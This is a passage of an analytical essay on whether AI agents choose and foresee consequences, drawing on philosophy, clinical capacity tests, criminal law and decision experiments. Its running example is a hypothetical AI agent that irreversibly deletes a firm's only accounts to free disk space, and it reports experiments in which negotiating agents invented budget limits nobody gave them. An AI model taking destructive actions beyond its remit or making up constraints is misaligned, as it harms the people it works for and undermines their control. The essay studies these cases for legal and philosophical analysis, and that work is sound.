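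Madva also finds it absurd to praise a being wholeheartedly while knowing for certain that it can feel nothing in response. He admits that he is relying on intuitions Levy does not share, and he aims partly to show how hard it is for either side to avoid relying on intuitions. His objection largely does not affect the question of choice, since he allows, for the sake of argument, that zombies can deliberate, control themselves and recall all their reasons. If he is right, a zombie that poisons a well does not belong in our practices of blame, but it may still have chosen the well over the alternatives because it expected people to die.

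### Four complaints against machines

In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, the philosopher Kenneth Himma says that a moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely and know right from wrong, and that both capacities presuppose consciousness. To choose freely, an agent must at least be the direct cause of what it does. If someone injects a man with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry, for example, the man does not choose his outburst. To know right from wrong, an agent must understand moral concepts, grasp basic principles such as the wrongness of harming the innocent, see which facts make a principle relevant, and apply the principle correctly to clear cases.

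Yet Himma acknowledges that his description of these capacities doesn't mention experience. He requires consciousness because he thinks praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can feel things like pride and shame. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, partly agrees. If the purpose of praising someone is to make her happy, there is no purpose in praising a machine that cannot be happy. But if the machine helped a stranger because helping was right, that would still be to its credit. Himma also requires that the agent be the direct cause of its behaviour, which doesn't clearly exclude machines either. Developers shape a model's dispositions long before it acts, but parents and teachers do the same for a child.

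Carissa Véliz argues in *Moral zombies* (2021) that algorithms lack autonomy and cannot respond to moral reasons because they are not sentient. When people consider an action, she writes, they imagine the pleasure or pain it might cause, and this moves them to act or refrain. She doesn't require an agent to have felt every kind of pain, but she argues that a machine with no sense of what pleasure and pain are could predict suffering without being able to care about it.

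Semler replies that a machine could want others to be well off and act on that desire. She also points out that people often do the right thing without feeling drawn to it, and that fear and self-interest can lead them to do wrong. Her reply assumes that a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action. Many philosophers accept this, but someone who thinks that wanting always includes a feeling will say that Semler has described a mechanism that only imitates desire.

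Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that nobody can program a machine to make moral judgments, because no set of rules captures morality. They also suggested that moral judgment may need a felt quality, and Purves and Jenkins later argued, with Brian Talbot, that robots without consciousness cannot act for reasons. In *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, Jenkins and Purves (2016) name empathy as one of the capacities that robots will plausibly lack. Semler answers that the argument about rules concerns programming, not consciousness, and a machine need not follow a rulebook. This reply has become stronger with language models, which learn mostly from examples, although that doesn't guarantee good judgment. Semler also finds no explanation in their work of why acting for reasons should require feeling.

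John Haugeland made a broader complaint in 1979, writing that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". In the disk-space example, the clerk may lose his job if the accounts disappear, and he may feel sorry for his colleagues. The AI agent has nothing of its own to lose, even if giving it the goal of protecting the accounts changes what it does.

One proposal is to build an artificial agent with needs of its own, in the hope that it could then experience choice. A robot that had to keep its battery charged and its joints cool, and that would break down for good if it failed, would have to weigh each task against its own survival. K. D. Farnsworth suggested something similar in 2017. He thought the main obstacle to free will in present-day robots was that they are not what he called Kantian wholes. The term comes from Kant's idea that the parts of a living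 thing exist for the sake of one another and of the whole.

Giving a robot needs would answer Haugeland's complaint in one sense, because the robot's choices would then have consequences for it. But needs would not by themselves produce experience. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its dock when its battery runs low, and hardly anyone thinks it feels hungry. Whether a more elaborate system of needs would produce feeling depends on what causes feeling, and there is no agreed theory of that.

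### Semler's robot

Semler imagines philosophers joining a team that is building a robot to be a moral agent, meaning that it can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. The team can give the robot any capacity except felt experience. The robot has access consciousness, which Semler takes to be plainly necessary. She then asks whether it could have each of four capacities that a moral agent needs.

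Semler starts from the standard theory of action, of which Davidson's is a version, and argues that the beliefs, desires and intentions behind an intentional act need not feel like anything. Someone who packs her passport for a trip to Zurich relies on her belief that Switzerland is a country, though she may never think about it. A teacher can want a marker to write on the whiteboard without feeling any longing. Some theories tie desire to pleasure, but if pleasure comes from getting what one wants, it is an effect of the desire and so distinct from it.

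The second capacity is having moral concepts, which for Semler means being able to apply them correctly, including in new combinations. Pain is the hardest case for her, since most people learn what pain is by feeling it. She replies that we also have a concept of pain from the outside, which we use when we think about other people's pain. The robot could know that those in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes behaviour. She thinks this is enough for the robot to know its obligations. Raffaele Rodogno had argued that a person blind from birth, even with a device that identifies colours, cannot fully grasp "red", and that someone without moral emotions likewise cannot grasp "wrong". Semler thinks this asks too much. The blind person can learn that blue calms people and even work out why red might suggest anger.

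The third capacity, responsiveness to moral reasons, has three parts. Suppose the robot can take a short path home that would injure a bystander or a longer, safe one. It must notice the bystander, count the injury as a reason against the short path, and take the longer path for that reason. It must also be able to decide differently when the facts are different. Semler thinks that at each stage the robot has to get the information and use it, but it doesn't matter how the robot gets it.

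The fourth is moral understanding. Semler accepts that someone could follow a moral rulebook perfectly and understand nothing, so the robot needs more than correct behaviour. She borrows a test from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, give one in their own words, infer from the reasons that the act is wrong, and supply the reasons when told that it is wrong. They can also do the last two in similar cases. These are all abilities to reason. Semler treats empathy similarly. She distinguishes representing what another person feels from feeling it too, and argues that representing it can supply every reason relevant to a decision. Psychopaths are often good at representing others' feelings and poor at sharing them, but she suggests that they may still be moral agents, though bad ones.

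### The step from some experience to none

The last of these steps is the weakest. Semler uses examples to show that understanding doesn't require experience. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why being one matters. A man can understand what women face at work, and most people can see that it is wrong to hurt an octopus with no idea what an octopus's pain is like. Conversely, having sometimes felt sad doesn't mean that a person understands depression.

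However, everyone in these examples has felt *something*. The person who has never been a refugee has probably been frightened and cold. The examples show that no particular experience is necessary, which Véliz accepts, but not that an agent could understand suffering with no experience at all. The example about sadness shows only that a little experience is not sufficient, whereas Véliz says that some experience is necessary. Semler concedes that her claim is partly speculative, because no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. But she argues that her opponents now have to explain what experience adds that information cannot.

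Shepherd and Levy describe work that tries to do so. Preston Werner imagines two people watching youths pour petrol over a cat. One is an ordinary adult, while the other lacks empathy and has none of the usual bodily reaction. Werner argues that only the first person sees the badness of what is happening. If so, feeling gives us moral knowledge much as sight gives us knowledge of our surroundings. A well-known objection is that wrong acts often look just like permissible ones. Someone who sees one person shoot another in an alley can't tell by looking whether it was murder or self-defence.

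Even if Werner is right about people, his example shows that feeling is one way to learn that an act is bad, but not that it is the only way. The person without empathy can learn that burning hurts cats, as the blind person learns which things are red. Semler's argument therefore holds up reasonably well for *knowing* what an act will do to others. It is less secure for understanding why that matters, because a machine without feeling would have to learn how bad pain is from those who have felt it. Some philosophers think such second-hand knowledge is good enough to act on, and others think it leaves out the most important part.

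### List's three conditions

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) takes free will to be a capacity for choosing between courses of action, and gives three conditions that he thinks are together necessary and sufficient for it. The agent must pursue goals based on something like beliefs and desires, which he calls intentional agency. It must have alternative possibilities, meaning different things it could do. And it must have causal control, meaning that its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does. For example, a committee member has causal control over raising her arm to vote if she would not have raised it without intending to vote "yes", and would still have raised it with that intention in slightly different circumstances.

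List starts from Dennett's intentional stance to find out whether a system meets the conditions. Dennett counts anything usefully predictable from that stance as an agent by definition, which List thinks makes agency depend too much on the observer. List treats successful explanation only as evidence of agency, just as physicists treat the success of explanations by gravity as evidence that gravity is real.

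List argues that a computer may have alternatives even though a deterministic program in exactly the same state always does the same thing, because what is possible depends on the level of description. If we specify only an agent's beliefs and goals, and leave out the detail of its circuits or neurons, more than one action may be open to it. He holds that this level is the one that matters for choice, since we explain voting or shopping by assuming that people have options, without mentioning their neurons. The objection that these options appear only because we have left out detail would count against human choice too, as would Weizenbaum's argument from a single possible outcome.

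A chess computer seems to satisfy the conditions too easily. It considers every legal move and picks the one that scores best. A thermostat, too, might be said to "believe" that the room is cold and "want" it warmer. List denies that either has free will, because we can explain both at least as well without mentioning choice. The thermostat is a switch that responds to temperature, and the chess computer follows a fixed rule that determines the next position from the current one. He would attribute free will only to systems that are clearly better explained as choosing agents than in any other way.

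This works for the thermostat, whose rule fits in a sentence, but it is less convincing for chess. Nobody could write out the next position for every position, so the only practical way to state the rule is to say that the computer plays the move that scores best. That brings the goal back in, and List admits in a footnote that one might argue this. A strong chess program is therefore a borderline case by his own criterion. James Moor thought that even a checkers program made decisions.

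List holds that consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for free will. A zombie, which lacks consciousness, would meet all three of his conditions, while a being that had experiences but controlled nothing would fail them. He accepts that consciousness and free will may always go together in animals, and that some philosophers think a being cannot have beliefs and goals without consciousness. He deliberately builds as little as possible into his definitions to keep these questions separate. He also separates free will from moral responsibility, which requires moral thinking as well. He therefore thinks that great apes plausibly have free will although they are not morally responsible.

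### Whether current AI agents already choose

List offers a way to investigate the question but does not say that any present system has free will. Frank Martela applied the same three conditions in a 2025 paper, but he claims that generative agents built on large language models have "functional free will", which he distinguishes from physical free will. List is sympathetic but dislikes the label because it suggests something inferior to real free will.

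Other recent writers argue that current AI systems lack genuine agency because they work within objectives that others have set, do not shape their own dealings with the world, and cannot reflect critically on their values. But these writers allow that a future machine might have a limited kind of moral agency without consciousness. Sven Nyholm made a related point in 2018, arguing that robots act only in collaboration with the people who start and supervise them. List replies that a system that waits for instructions may still choose while carrying them out, somewhat as a hibernating animal is an agent again when it wakes. He also imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for months and responds to threats nobody has defined in advance.

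The most serious doubt about language models is whether their beliefs and goals are stable. A model may answer a question differently when someone rephrases it, in which case it may have no settled belief on the matter. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, whom List cites, think that a network trained only to predict text might still develop beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction. They regard whether this happens as largely an empirical question.

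List's test of causal control suggests how to check this in the AI agent that deleted the accounts. We can change its goal from freeing space to protecting records and see whether it spares the folder. Then we can restore the original goal, vary details that should not matter, such as the folder's name or the wording of the request, and see whether it still deletes the folder. If changing the goal alters the agent's behaviour and changing those details doesn't, that is good evidence that the goal controls what it does. If a synonym changes the outcome, Martela's claim is doubtful for that agent, whatever free will turns out to be.

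### Facts and words

We can tell whether a dispute is about facts or about the meaning of "choice" by asking whether two people would still disagree if they knew everything about how a system works and what it would do.

Part of the disagreement between Martela and the sceptics would disappear. Evidence can settle whether an AI agent adjusts its plans when its situation changes and whether its goals stay the same from one conversation to the next, but not whether a goal that a developer installed can count as the agent's own. People do not choose their hunger or their upbringing either, so someone who says that only self-chosen goals count needs to explain how people meet that standard.

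Levy's dispute with King and Carruthers is partly factual, since neuroscientists could find out how many of a person's values influence what gets her attention. If only some do, the two sides could still disagree about how many are enough to make an act hers.

Two factual questions remain open between Véliz and Semler. One is whether a machine without experience could pass all of Hills's tests in unfamiliar cases. The other is whether a given machine lacks experience, which is not settled by a workspace-like structure such as researchers have reported in a language model. But even if a machine passed every test and everyone agreed that it felt nothing, Semler would say that it understands what it does to people, while Véliz would say that it only has information about them. Further tests could not settle this disagreement, because Semler and Véliz would already agree about what the tests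 had found.

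## How courts and doctors test whether someone understands the consequences

Philosophers disagree about what choosing requires, but when a patient refuses an operation, someone has to decide, often the same day, whether the refusal stands. Doctors and judges have long made such decisions, and their tests rely heavily on questions about consequences.

Under section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, a person is able to make a decision for herself only if she can understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate her decision. The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way or of not deciding. A patient who keeps postponing a decision about her infected foot needs to understand what the delay may do to it.

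The standard is deliberately low. It is enough for the patient to understand an explanation in simple language or pictures, even if they forget it soon afterwards. *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a guide by the mental health charity Mind, adds that an unwise decision doesn't mean a person lacks capacity. Assessors look for a general understanding of the consequences and signs of it in how the person behaves.

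### Four abilities and an interview

Many American courts use a similar list, which the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso turned into a method for clinics. *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (Appelbaum, 2007) describes four abilities. The patient must express a choice. She must understand what the doctor has told her, which the doctor checks by asking her to repeat it in her own words. She must appreciate that it applies to her, so the doctor asks what she believes is wrong with her and what she expects to happen without treatment. And she must reason about the options, comparing them and explaining her preference. The doctor assesses her reasoning, not her conclusion, because patients have a right to make unreasonable choices.

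Grisso and Appelbaum's interview, the MacCAT-T, takes about 20 minutes. The interviewer explains the patient's illness, the recommended treatment and the alternatives, then asks questions and scores each answer 0, 1 or 2. *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent* gives the maximum scores as 6 for understanding, 4 for appreciation, 8 for reasoning and 2 for expressing a choice. The manual has no pass mark or total score. According to *Behavioral and Psychological Symptoms Impact Clinical Competence in Alzheimer's Disease*, patients earn some of the reasoning points by naming consequences the interviewer hasn't mentioned, so they can't get full marks by repeating the explanation.

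Patients often have some of these abilities but not others. In *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease*, 76 people with the disease averaged 1.8 out of 2 for stating a choice, but only 0.7 out of 2 for understanding the benefits and risks. Stating a choice clearly is therefore weak evidence that a patient understands its consequences.

Doctors often fail to notice when a patient cannot competently consent to treatment. Appelbaum cites a study of 302 medical inpatients in which as many as 48 per cent could not, and their clinical teams had noticed only about a quarter of these. Evidently a patient can keep up an ordinary conversation on the ward without understanding what she is agreeing to. When five doctors rated videotaped assessments, they agreed little more than chance would produce, with a kappa of 0.14 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Giving doctors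 the legal criteria raised it to 0.46.

### Knowing the risks but not believing them

Appelbaum discusses a 75-year-old woman with diabetes and a gangrenous ulcer on her left foot. Her surgeon recommends amputation below the knee. She refuses, saying that she has lived long enough and wants to die with her body intact. Her doctor of fifteen years thinks she has become confused over the past year and may be depressed. Even so, Appelbaum would consider her competent to refuse if she can state her decision, understands her condition, appreciates that she will probably die without the operation and can weigh the options. Because her life is at stake, he would require her to do relatively well on each ability. Some writers object to raising the standard when the stakes are higher.

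Now suppose she repeats everything correctly, including that untreated gangrene can kill, but adds that none of it concerns her because her foot is only bruised. An interviewer might give her 6 out of 6 for understanding, 2 out of 2 for expressing a choice and 5 out of 8 for reasoning, since she compares the options sensibly given what she believes. But she gets 0 out of 4 for appreciation, because she denies that she has the disease and that treatment could help her. It would be a mistake to add these marks up and treat 13 out of 20 as a pass, because good marks elsewhere can't make up for the missing belief. In Anscombe's terms, she has refused an operation on a bruised foot without choosing to risk dying of gangrene.

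The English Act does not list appreciation separately, so a judge would have to treat her disbelief as a failure to understand the information or to use it. *Insight Under Scrutiny in the Court of Protection*, a survey of judgments from the court that hears capacity cases, describes some in which incapacity followed directly from a lack of "insight". In one, a man lacked capacity to decide where to live because he had no insight into his care needs.

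A doctor can misjudge insight. In *Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study, a psychiatrist describes a woman with a brain disease caused by HIV who said that she did not have HIV. He could not tell whether she could no longer process the fact or did not want it to be true. The psychiatrists interviewed disagreed about whether denial without brain damage could remove capacity. They also worried that some patients play down their problems so that they can stay in their own homes. The woman with the bruised foot might likewise know that she has gangrene but not admit it. Her answers would then make her seem less capable than she is.

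*Beyond Cognition* argues that a mood disorder can also change the weight a patient gives to risks and benefits, so that she cannot appreciate what a treatment might do for her. *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* reviews Grisso and Appelbaum's 1995 study of 92 people in hospital with major depression. Twenty-two were impaired in understanding, appreciation or reasoning, and half of these were impaired in appreciation. This suggests that disturbed feelings can damage appreciation, but it doesn't show whether a being without feelings could have it.

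### Four states of mind in criminal law

Unlike doctors, who ask about consequences before a decision takes effect, criminal courts ask about them after the harm is done. The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute drafted as a model for US states, distinguishes four mental states. Oregon's definitions use very similar words (Oregon Department of Justice, 2025). The table applies the four mental states to the clerk who deletes the only copy of the firm's accounts.

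| Mental state | How the person stands to the result | The clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | It is his conscious object to cause it | He deletes the folder in order to ruin the firm |
| Knowledge | He is aware that it is practically certain | He only wants disk space, but knows that the accounts will be lost |
| Recklessness | He consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it | He suspects that there is no backup and deletes the folder anyway |
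| Negligence | He should be aware of such a risk | It never occurs to him that the folder might matter |

Knowledge requires awareness that a result is nearly certain, and recklessness requires awareness of a risk. Purpose requires an aim but no confidence of success. Like Davidson's carbon-copy writer, a poor marksman who shoots at a distant enemy acts with purpose even if he expects to miss. Negligence requires no awareness, only a failure to notice what a reasonable person would have noticed.

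The Code also deals with people who avoid finding out. If an offence requires knowledge of a fact, awareness of a high probability that it is true is enough, unless the person actually believes it is not. A clerk who strongly suspects that the folder holds the accounts, and deliberately leaves it unopened, therefore counts as knowing that they are there.

In the book that Simons reviews in *Retributivism Refined*, Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan hold that guilt should always require conscious awareness of a risk, so they would abolish criminal negligence. Under the Code, a person can be guilty of some offences because of a result she never thought about, which means she is blamed, like Sher's forgetful mother, for something she did not choose.

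### The trial of a sleepwalker

None of these mental states matters unless the defendant has performed a voluntary act or failed to perform an act he was capable of. Under the Code, a movement during unconsciousness or sleep is not voluntary. A movement that comes from the person's own effort or determination is voluntary even when it is habitual, so the clerk who clears the largest folder out of habit has performed a voluntary act.

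Canadian law has a similar rule, which the Supreme Court of Canada applied in *R. v. Parks* (1992) to Kenneth Parks, who had killed his mother-in-law. The defence called five medical experts, and the prosecution called none to contradict them. In the evidence quoted in the judgment, counsel asks whether Parks had the capacity to intend anything, appreciated what he was doing, would have understood the consequences, and could have stopped. The answer each time is no. Three of the judges explained that automatism, the legal term for such behaviour, concerns the requirement that a criminal act be voluntary. The law therefore treated Parks as not having acted at all, rather than as having acted without understanding the consequences.

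The experts said Parks lacked foresight and control as well as consciousness, so his acquittal alone gives little support to Levy's argument from sleepwalking.

The form of the verdict also depends on factors unrelated to awareness. In an English case, Burgess hit a friend on the head with a video recorder, apparently while sleepwalking. A defence doctor said his condition was pathological and could recur, and the trial ended in a finding of insanity. The experts in Parks's case said that he was not ill and was extremely unlikely to do such a thing again, so he went free. The Canadian judges said that the distinction between insanity and other automatism depends partly on protecting the public. Grant and Spitz, in *Criminal Law-Defences-Automatism-Accused Killing While Sleepwalking*, complain that the judgments neither clarified that distinction satisfactorily nor settled where sleepwalking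 falls.

### Interviewing the AI agent

Suppose a clinician could interview the AI agent just before it deletes the accounts. The agent could easily state a choice and explain in its own words what deletion does. It could probably also earn the points for reasoning, by comparing deletion with compressing the folder or by naming a consequence nobody had mentioned, such as a late tax return. It would retain the information long enough if the folder listing was still in the text it was reading when it issued the command.

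Its answers alone would not show that it *uses* the information. To test that, we would again have to swap its warning for a different one and see whether the command changes.

Full marks would also be weaker evidence about the AI agent than about a patient. Clinicians presume that an adult can make decisions, and they look for something that has gone wrong. Section 2 of the Act, reproduced in Mental Health Law Online's *MCA 2005 s2*, requires that the inability result from an impairment or disturbance of "the mind or brain". The interview works because people who can explain a risk in their own words can usually act on it too, and clinicians know many of the illnesses that leave someone with only one of these abilities. We have no comparable experience with language models, which learn from text full of well-explained risks. A pass would show that the agent can report the information and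 combine it with other facts, but not that it has whatever else normally comes with those abilities in people. A failure would be more informative. If the agent could not name the loss when asked, or contradicted itself whenever the clinician rephrased the question, we would have good reason to doubt that it had weighed the loss.

Appreciation is the hardest ability to test because it is unclear what the agent's own situation is. When the patient accepts that the gangrene is in her foot, she accepts that the danger is real, that the surgeon will act on her answer, and that she herself may die. The agent might register that the folder is real and that its command will run, yet have nothing of its own to lose. In *Conceptions of decision-making capacity in psychiatry*, a study based on interviews with Swedish psychiatrists, one says that understanding the consequences of a decision comes down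 to "What's it gonna be like for me?", but the AI agent may not experience the consequences at all.

But the psychiatrist's question suits patients because they are deciding about their own bodies. If a patient lacks capacity, her husband may have to decide about the amputation, and he can do so even though the leg isn't his. The clerk also decides about something that belongs to others. For anyone in that position, appreciation mainly means treating the facts as true of the case at hand. The AI agent would lack it if it wrote "this cannot be undone" and then handled the folder just as it would an invented one in an exercise. The patient who can talk about gangrene in general but doesn't connect it with her foot lacks appreciation in much the same way.

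We could test this by giving the agent the same warning about two folders, with evidence that one is a dummy and the other holds the firm's only accounts. If it deletes the dummy and keeps the accounts, and still does so when the names and wording change, it connects the warning with the actual firm. Someone who agrees with Véliz might reply that nobody appreciates a loss without having felt one. No interview could show that the agent has felt a loss.

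In a criminal court, the agent's warning would be useful evidence if a person had written it. A jury could infer that the writer knew the deletion was permanent. It could not infer purpose, because the aim was to free space, and the jury would need further evidence that the writer knew what the folder held. The Code is harder to apply to the agent, because purpose requires a "conscious object" and recklessness means that someone "consciously disregards" a risk. If these words refer to access consciousness, experiments could help settle whether the agent meets them, but if they refer to felt experience, the answer depends on the dispute between Block and the workspace theorists. Negligence avoids this problem, but it compares the defendant with a reasonable person, and nobody has established what a reasonable AI agent would notice.

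### Whose state of mind counts

*The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) asks whose mental state a court should examine when someone tries to escape responsibility by leaving a controversial decision to a model. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) say they think current AI systems do not have intentions in the way humans do. If liability always depended on intention, a firm might escape it by using a program in place of an employee. They therefore propose that courts presume a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They would also hold its designers and users to a standard of reasonable care, even where a human who did the same thing would be liable only for recklessness or worse.

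Ayres and Balkin defend this difference by explaining why the law sometimes requires a guilty mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, a case about online threats, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that the speaker understood he was putting others in fear. Without that requirement, fear of prosecution might keep people from saying lawful things. A program has no such fear and no liberty to protect. If a language model invents a list of crimes and attributes them to a real person, Ayres and Balkin would ask whether its designers took reasonable care, as a court would with a defective product, rather than whether the model acted with malice. This test applies regardless of what the model foresaw, so no one has to find that out.

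In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that the law can treat what an AI system does as intentional for some purposes. Judges already infer intent from conduct and attribute it to corporations, so legal intent has never been simply a report on someone's inner state. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a court enforced a man's written agreement to sell his farm, although he said he had signed it as a joke, because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he meant it.

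Gervais and Nay also ran two experiments. In the first, an AI agent had to build a small web server while the experimenters introduced faults such as missing software and corrupted settings. In fifty trials it never switched to a different goal, and it succeeded more often when it faced all four kinds of fault at once than when the faults were mild. In the second, pairs of agents negotiated software licences a hundred times. They agreed every time, and invented budget limits that nobody had given them.

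These results are evidence of persistence, which courts use to infer purpose. They are much weaker evidence of awareness of consequences, since an agent can keep trying to free disk space without foreseeing the loss of the accounts. Gervais and Nay say that Claude Code, an AI coding agent, designed, ran and provisionally evaluated the experiments with little human steering. Independent researchers should repeat the experiments before a court relies on the results.

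Despite these findings, Gervais and Nay would not attribute a guilty mind to the AI system itself, because punishment makes sense only for something we can meaningfully blame. Instead, they use the experiments as evidence against the people who deploy such systems. A firm that knows its agents work around obstacles, and still lets one act with few restrictions in a hospital or a bank, may be consciously disregarding a risk. *Operational Agency* (2026) similarly proposes treating the goal that developers optimised a system for as evidence of the developers' own state of mind.

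*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) doubts that courts would ever accept that an AI system has intentions. It also finds the reasoning behind the European Union's AI Act circular on this point, because a developer counts as intending any foreseeable outcome. Someone who should have foreseen a harm is then treated the same as someone who wanted it. That may be acceptable for deciding who pays compensation, but it would erase the differences between the Code's four mental states.

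Parks's defence might apply to some machines. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers systems that learn by trial and error which actions are rewarded, without a model that predicts what each action will do. It raises the possibility that their behaviour is a kind of automatism, in which case they might be unable to act intentionally. A court that accepted the comparison could still hold the firm that deployed the system responsible.

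Even if the AI agent were made a legal person, courts would still need a human to hold responsible. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) presents a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who points out that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers with legal personality have always acted through human officeholders. Courts can find, question and prosecute these people. In the case of the lost accounts, a court could at least question whoever gave the agent permission to delete files.

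In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose designing AI agents from the start to obey the law, because these agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal for a person. Under this proposal, what an agent can foresee matters again, because it cannot reliably obey a law against destroying financial records unless it can recognise, before issuing a command, that the command would destroy some.

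## Experiments on whether people choose well without awareness of outcomes

Doctors and courts find out what a person foresees mainly by asking. They assume that someone who cannot name an option's consequences has not weighed them. Psychologists have tested this assumption by having people choose repeatedly between options that win or lose money, then comparing how well they choose with what they can say about the options.

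### The Iowa Gambling Task

The best-known of these tests is a card game that neurologists at the University of Iowa developed to study patients with brain damage. *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) describes the rules. A player receives $2,000 in play money and four decks of cards. Every card pays a fixed sum, and some cards also carry a penalty. The game stops after 100 cards, which the player doesn't know.

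| Deck | Gain per card | Losses per ten cards | Net result of ten cards | Expected value of one card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $1,250 | −$250 | −$25 |
| B | $100 | $1,250 | −$250 | −$25 |
| C | $50 | $250 | +$250 | +$25 |
| D | $50 | $250 | +$250 | +$25 |

Ten cards from deck A pay $100 each and cost $1,250 in total, so the expected value of a card, meaning its average result, is a loss of $25. Over 100 cards, a player who drew only from A and B would lose $2,500 on average, which is more than the loan, and one who drew only from C and D would win $2,500. In the standard version, deck A spreads its losses over five cards in every ten, while deck B puts the whole $1,250 on one card. A player who hasn't yet drawn that card has good reason to think B is the best deck.

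In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), Bechara and his colleagues tested ten healthy people and six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. From the twentieth card on, they stopped the game every ten cards to ask the players what they knew and how they felt about it. They also recorded skin conductance, which rises when emotion makes a person sweat slightly. On average, the healthy players reported a hunch about the decks around card 50 and could explain which decks were good around card 80. But before they had a hunch, they had already begun to favour the good decks and to sweat more in the five seconds before drawing from a bad one. The team concluded that unconscious biases guide people's choices before conscious knowledge does.

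This result depends heavily on the questions players are asked. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with healthy players only and without the sweat measurements. One group answered the original open questions, and the results matched those of 1997. The other group answered a questionnaire, described in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, that asked them to rate each deck, give their reasons, and estimate its average net result, its typical wins and losses, and how many losses to expect in ten cards. Most of these players knew a good deal about the decks, and they reported the better strategy more reliably than they followed it. Detailed questions may prompt people to work out what they would otherwise have left vague, but they can do so only if they have noticed the wins and losses.

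Bechara and his colleagues call these results fascinating but reply that they do not undermine the somatic marker hypothesis. The hypothesis holds that people learn to attach emotional signals to the outcomes they predict, and that these signals, conscious or not, help them decide. They also note that the sweating began at a stage when even Maia and McClelland think players had only minimal knowledge.

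In *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, Fernie and Tunney report results that challenge both sides. Most of their players acquired useful knowledge about when the Iowa team had said they would. When first asked, players could name one of the best decks so far, usually A or B, but they struggled to keep up once those decks began to produce losses. However, their choices improved after they had the knowledge, and the improvement did not follow a difference in sweating between good and bad decks. Results from the game are therefore poor evidence that people can choose well without knowing anything about the outcomes. Players see every card and payment, so it is always possible that they have partial knowledge that a vague question misses.

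### Learning from cues that people cannot see

A stricter method is to hide part of the situation. In *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues (2008) flashed abstract symbols on a screen for 33 or 50 milliseconds, with a scrambled pattern before and after each one so that the 20 participants would not see it. On every trial, participants decided whether to take a risk. Depending on the symbol, the risky response won £1, lost £1 or made no difference, and the safe response never won or lost anything. Participants could see how much money they won or lost.

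By the end, participants responded correctly on 63 per cent of trials, where guessing would give 50, and won £7.50 on average. To check awareness, the experimenters showed them pairs of masked symbols and asked whether the two differed. Participants were right 48 per cent of the time, so they were guessing.

A simple formula fitted their choices. It has one number for each symbol, and after each risky response that number moves part of the way towards the amount just won or lost. If the number starts at 0 and moves a fifth of the way each time, a £1 win takes it to 0.20 and a second win takes it to 0.36. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to rewards, rose and fell with these numbers. The formula tracks how much acting on a symbol has tended to win or lose, but not what happened or why. Even if the finding is right, the participants may have become inclined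 to act on some symbols without foreseeing any outcome.

Later attempts mostly failed. Skora, Yeomans and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans*, ran a more sensitive version of the experiment, then another in which they hid the symbols by a different method, shortened the delay before the outcome, and replaced money with a more basic kind of reward. Participants did not learn in either experiment. Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2023), in *Feasibility of unconscious instrumental conditioning*, set out to repeat the original design with a preregistered plan. FORRT's *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the attempt as a failure.

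*Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning* (Mastropasqua and Turatto, 2015), however, found that participants did learn from hidden symbols, though only when they attended to the place where the symbol appeared. But *Cue discriminability predicts instrumental conditioning* (Reber, Samimizad and Mormann, 2018) links learning to how well people can tell the symbols apart, so occasional glimpses of the symbols may explain some of the positive results.

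The teams also measured awareness differently. Pessiglione and colleagues tested it in a separate block of 120 trials at the end. A person could get 58 per cent right in that block and still count as guessing, but the group averaged 48 per cent, so it is unlikely that many people could do better than chance. Skora's team asked participants after every trial whether the symbol was symmetrical and whether they had any confidence in their answer. The team discarded any trial in which the answer was correct and the participant had even a hunch. This removed about 17 per cent of the trials in Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2022), *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning*.

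The researchers also recorded heartbeats in that study, because the heart normally slows more after bad news about a choice than after good news. This difference appeared only when participants had seen the symbol, which suggests that the body's response to mistakes, which resembles the signals the Iowa team proposed, disappears without awareness. The comparison is flawed because participants did not demonstrably learn on the trials with visible symbols either, perhaps because there were too few such trials.

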